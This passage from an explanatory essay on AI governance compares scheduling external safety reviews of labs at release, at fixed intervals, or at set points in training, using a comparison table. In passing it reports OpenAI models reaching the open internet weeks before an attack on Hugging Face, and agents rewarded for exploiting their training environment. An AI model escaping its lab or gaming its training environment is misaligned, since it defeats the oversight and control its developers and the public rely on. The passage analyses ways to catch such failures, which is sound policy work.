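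A release date may also give reviewers bargaining power, because they can delay something the lab wants. Anthropic made several concessions to officials while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were off the market. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited "significant progress" when he allowed a limited return of Mythos, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). By contrast, the labs in METR's periodic review could have left the review without announcing it, and no product's release depended on the result.

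But officials had this bargaining power over Anthropic because they could legally keep the models off the market. A launch date gives a reviewer without that authority much less bargaining power, and the reviewer may be hurt by the deadline, as SecureBio was when it had four days to test Astra. A regulator could also gain bargaining power earlier if labs needed approval to start training, since labs want to train new models as much as they want to sell them.

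### Three schedules compared

Review at release, at fixed intervals and at set points in training would each catch different harms.

| | Just before release | At fixed intervals | At set points in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms it can catch | Misuse by customers, weak safeguards, dangerous open weights | Poor monitoring inside a lab, growing reliance on AI for research, risks from unreleased models | Training that rewards cheating, insecure test systems, poor protection of weights |
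| Harms it is likely to miss | Harm before launch, and models the lab never sells | Problems that start and do damage between reviews | Misuse of the finished product, and flaws in safeguards not yet built |
| Would the public see the result? | Often, in a system card or a reviewer's report, but sometimes after launch | Yes, if the reviewer can publish, though with redactions | Probably little of it, because training methods are trade secrets |

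Periodic review can reveal models that the public would otherwise not know about. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed "Model 2", a model stronger than any it sold, which it had no plans to release and which a product's system card would not have disclosed. The company said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

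The main weakness of fixed intervals is that a problem can develop between reviews. OpenAI first saw models reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Reviews every three months would have a 46% chance (6/13) of falling within a given six-week period, and reviews every six months would have a 23% chance. Even a well-timed review would have to report quickly, but METR's findings about February and March came out in May.

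Mowshowitz worries that a lab could write a periodic report that meets the law's requirements without being candid. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic wrote a weaker framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the weaker framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Reviews during training would need a clear list of events that trigger them, such as the start of a large training run or the first wide use of a model by staff. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposed law would require labs to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training or internal deployment. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators to examine how labs train their models as well as the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They might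 have noticed that OpenAI was rewarding agents for exploiting their environment. But they would learn less about how customers might misuse a model, because its abilities change as training continues and the lab may not have built its safeguards yet.

The public would probably see little of the evidence from such reviews, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its research. A reviewer could still publish the date of each check, the questions asked and whether the lab went ahead against the reviewer's advice, without revealing how the lab trains its models.

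A serious incident could also trigger a review. If OpenAI had been required to stop and call in outsiders when its models first reached the open internet, the review would have started about six weeks before the attack. A lab might prefer not to report its own failures, so the rule would work only if employees could safely report them to the reviewer directly.
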